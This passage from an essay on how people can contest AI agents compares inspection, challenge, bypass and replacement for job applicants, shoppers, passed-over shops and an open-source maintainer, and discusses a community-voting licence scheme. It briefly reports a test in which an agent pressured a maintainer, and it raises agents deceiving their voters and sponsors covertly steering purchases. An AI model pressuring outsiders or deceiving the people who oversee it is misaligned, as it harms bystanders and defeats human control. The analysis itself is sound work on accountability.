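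Kistler and Bhaumik's claim would therefore strengthen inspection and, to some extent, challenge. An applicant could have a wrong job title corrected, but she would find it harder to prove that she isn't an introvert. She wouldn't gain a bypass, because an employer might drop anyone who refused permission. The Act also allows damages of $100 to $1,000 for each wilful violation, without requiring applicants to prove that they deserved the job, so damages for four hundred applicants could total between $40,000 and $400,000.

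Eightfold replies that it makes software for employers' internal use and isn't a consumer reporting agency, the kind of company the Act regulates. MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026) describes the motion. The court had apparently not ruled on it by the autumn. Epstein Becker Green says the judge heard oral argument on 4 August, but Mondaq says she cancelled the hearing and is deciding from the written arguments.

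A win against Eightfold could make claims like Mobley's easier to bring, because applicants who received a notice would know that software had scored them. A new Connecticut law may also help by requiring employers there, from October 2027, to tell applicants when they are dealing with automated decision technology. Epstein Becker Green advises that the notice should include the product's trade name and the personal data it analyses.

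### The shopper and the shop

If the shopper's agent orders bad shoes, she can return them, do her own shopping next time or change assistants. She is least able to inspect the decision, because a sponsor may have influenced it without her knowledge.

The shop that the agent passed over can't return anything or replace the shopper's agent. It is protected only when the shopper's interests happen to match its own. Suppose it sells the same shoes for $8 less than the shop the agent chose. If the shopper notices that she overpaid, she has a reason to switch to an agent that finds the cheaper shop. If both shops charge the same price, she has no reason to switch, even if the agent never shows her the other shop again. Competition between agents is therefore better at getting shoppers good prices than at getting sellers fair treatment.

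### A stranger to the agent

In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, reported on a test in which an agent pressured an open-source maintainer. Maintainers, who are often volunteers, look after software that anyone may use and copy, and decide which proposed changes to accept. A test can't show how often this happens outside a laboratory. But a maintainer who received such messages would, unusually, have no application, order or contract with the agent's owner.

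She might not know whether the messages came from software. If she knew they did, she would still need to find out who was running it. An identifier linked to a responsible person would help her more than a complete log, since she already knows what the agent did to her. Without an identifier, she can complain to the website that hosts the project, which may suspend the account but can't necessarily stop the owner from opening another.

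The bypass test asks whether people can get what they want some other way. That makes sense for the applicant, who wants a job, and the customer, who wants a refund, but it fits the maintainer badly because she wants the agent to leave her alone. She could block it or close her project to contributions from strangers, but then she would also lose useful contributions. If ten strangers a month send her good repairs, she would lose all ten by closing the project to strangers to keep out one agent.

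Replacing the agent wouldn't help her either if its owner gave the new one the same instructions. She needs the owner, the provider or perhaps the hosting website to stop the agent, since they have the power to do so.

The table rates each party's usual position. These ratings are judgments, and a local law or a helpful company could change any of them.

| Affected party | Inspection | Challenge | Bypass | Replacement |
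|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected job applicant | Weak: often only a short rejection | Partial: depends on local law and on evidence the employer holds | Weak: a contact at the firm or a job elsewhere | None: the employer chooses |
| Shopper who uses the agent | Partial: sees the order but perhaps not a sponsor's influence | Partial: can return goods or complain | Strong: can shop by hand | Strong: can switch assistants |
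| Shop the agent passes over | Very weak: may not know there was a decision | Very weak: competition law in a few cases | Partial: can find other customers but not that shopper | None: the shopper chooses |
| Maintainer whom a stranger's agent pressures | Weak: may not learn who owns the agent | Partial: the hosting website may act | Partial: can block contributors, including useful ones | None: the owner chooses |

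### When one test works against another

Making an agent easier to leave can reduce the complaints that would improve it, as Hirschman's account of exit and voice predicts. Suppose an assistant often ignores delivery dates, and 200 of its 1,000 users either complain or leave. While switching is difficult, 150 complain and 50 leave. Once users can take their stored preferences with them, 50 complain and 150 leave. If each user pays $20 a month, the provider loses $3,000 a month instead of $1,000, so it has more reason to improve the assistant but less information about what is wrong. It could ask departing users why they left, but their answers wouldn't help a shop that the assistant had passed over, because the users don't know about the shop's problem either.

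Disclosing how an agent makes decisions can help people game them. Suppose that 100 of an employer's 400 applicants are suitable, and its agent selects CVs that mention "project management." Eighty of the suitable applicants and 60 of the others use the phrase, so 57% of the selected applicants are suitable. The employer then publishes the rule, and the remaining applicants add the phrase. The agent now selects all 400, of whom only 25% are suitable.

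This is a good argument against publishing criteria that are easy to fake, and an even better one against using them. It doesn't apply to a requirement such as a nursing licence, which applicants can meet only by getting the licence. It also doesn't justify hiding a rule against gaps in a CV, since an honest applicant can't remove the year she spent with her baby. An employer could keep some of the scoring formula secret and still tell each rejected applicant which facts counted against her. Applicants might compare their answers and work out the rule, but by then the employer could have replaced the phrase with a better test of ability.

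Companies may also search less thoroughly for faults if they must disclose all they find. A vendor that expects to hand its bias tests to people suing it may decide not to run them. The ruling on Workday's tests reduces this risk by protecting some work done for lawyers from disclosure, though not the facts. California's rules also encourage testing, because agencies there may consider a lack of bias testing when judging a discrimination complaint.

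A right of appeal can make an agent tolerable even when people can't avoid it, depending on what happens while they wait. Suppose a city's benefits agent wrongly stops a woman's payments of $300 a week, and she wins her appeal after ten weeks. The city pays her the missing $3,000, but her landlord evicted her in the sixth week. If the city had continued to pay her until it decided the appeal, the agent's mistake would have taken some of her time and worried her. The city would sometimes pay people who turned out not to qualify, and it might not recover the money. That seems fair if the city makes everyone use the agent, since the city can bear a loss more easily than a tenant can.

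The same appeal procedure can make the agent look better than it is. If few people appeal, the city may assume they are satisfied, when many have given up. The city could also close the counter where people can apply in person, on the grounds that anyone with a problem can appeal. Claimants could then no longer bypass the agent and would have to rely on appeals, which are slower.

### Can a community vote on an agent?

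Affected people would have more control if they could stop an agent together. Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, propose a system in which they decide at regular intervals whether an agent may continue to run. Each verified person has an allowance of a special currency and can spend it for or against the agent. To limit the influence of large contributions, the system takes the square root of each one, adds the roots and squares the total. If supporters contribute x₁, x₂ and so on, their support is:

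S⁺ = (√x₁ + √x₂ + …)²

Opposition, S⁻, follows the same formula. The agent may run if S⁺ reaches a minimum and exceeds S⁻ by a set margin. The margin for starting an agent is at least as large as the margin for continuing one. An agent that meets both conditions receives a digital licence for a limited amount of computing, and the hardware stops it when the licence runs out. Voters can't exceed a safety limit that outside experts have certified.

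In Chandra and colleagues' example, five supporters contribute 4 each and one objector contributes 36. The supporters contribute only 20 in total, but their support counts as (5 × 2)², or 100, against the objector's 36, so the agent runs if the minimum and margin allow it. This prevents one rich person from overruling five others, but it could also let five people who find an agent mildly useful overrule the one person it seriously harms. Even without the margin, that person would have to contribute 100, five times her opponents' total, to match them.

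The company that runs the agent must post a bond, which goes to objectors if a review confirms that the agent harmed them. But someone who never contributed to the opposition gets nothing from the bond, even if she didn't know about the vote. The bond also caps what the company can owe for harm while it stays within the authorised limits. If the bond is $100,000 and the agent does $250,000 of damage, the people it harmed bear the other $150,000. Chandra and colleagues offer companies this cap as a reason to join, since few would otherwise give outsiders the power to stop their products. They expect the system to suit cooperatives and cases where a regulator requires it.

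The four tests also leave a large problem unsolved, because the agent might persuade or deceive the people who vote on it. Judging the agent by verified results instead of its reputation would help, but only where someone can verify the results.

### Which agents fit?

Chandra and colleagues list seven conditions for this kind of control. The affected community must be identifiable and have the standing to authorise the agent. The agent's effects must be significant but reversible, and must grow with the computing it uses. People must disagree about whether the agent should run, it must run repeatedly, and someone must be able to verify what it did.

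They rate eight kinds of agent yes, partly or no on five of these conditions, and give each agent an overall rating. An agent that allocates a city's electricity gets five yeses and is rated a strong fit. One that moderates a community's posts gets three yeses, a partly for computing and a no for verifiable results, and is rated a medium fit. An agent that works for a member-owned business gets two yeses and three partlys, and is also rated a medium fit.

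If "yes" earns two points and "partly" earns one, the moderation agent and the member-owned business's agent both score 7 out of 10. Chandra and colleagues don't say that they add points, but doing so reproduces all their overall ratings, with 9 or 10 for a strong fit and 7 or 8 for a medium one. The two agents still differ in an important way. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that the part of the system that compensates people doesn't work where nobody can verify harm, so the moderation agent's community could vote but might never be able to prove that it was owed anything.

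A screening agent would be a poor fit because the applicants change with every vacancy, and an employer would deny that they have any standing to authorise its hiring methods. Restricting the agent's computing would also do little to limit the harm, because rejecting someone takes very little computing. Chandra and colleagues exclude personal assistants because each serves one person, which they think leaves no community to vote. This overlooks the shops affected when an assistant leaves them out. They consider agents that maintain open-source software a strong fit, but a project's members could control only an agent that they ran themselves, because a stranger's agent would arrive without their licence.

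### Why the scores shouldn't be added

*Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (Moreira et al., 2025) proposes a scale that combines more than twenty criteria into a score for how contestable an AI system is. A developer could use the score to check whether a new version is more contestable than the last. But a person with a complaint needs particular features to work, and high scores on other criteria can't make up for their absence.

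Take a shopping agent that books a $400 flight for the wrong day. The ticket is non-refundable. The user can read a complete log, book her own flights in future and change agents in five minutes, but nobody at the company handles complaints. On a scale of 0 to 10 for each test, it might compare with a rival as follows:

| | Inspection | Challenge | Bypass | Replacement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
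| Her agent | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| The rival | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 24 |

Her agent has the higher total, but she can't get her $400 back. With the rival, she would at least have someone to ask.

Using the lowest score instead of the total would identify her problem, but it would hide differences between other agents. A city's benefits agent that nobody can avoid would score 0 for bypass, even if the city corrected the agent's mistakes quickly and fairly. It would rank no better than an agent that nobody could avoid or challenge.

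The four results are more useful kept separate, because which ones matter depends on what the person needs. Someone who has already lost money or a job needs a challenge that works, and usually enough inspection to support it. Someone who fears the next decision may be safe if they can bypass or replace the agent, and otherwise needs a way to change its rules. The results should also stay separate for each group of people. If 10,000 shoppers rate an agent 9 and one maintainer rates it 0 because she can't make it stop, the average is still about 9.
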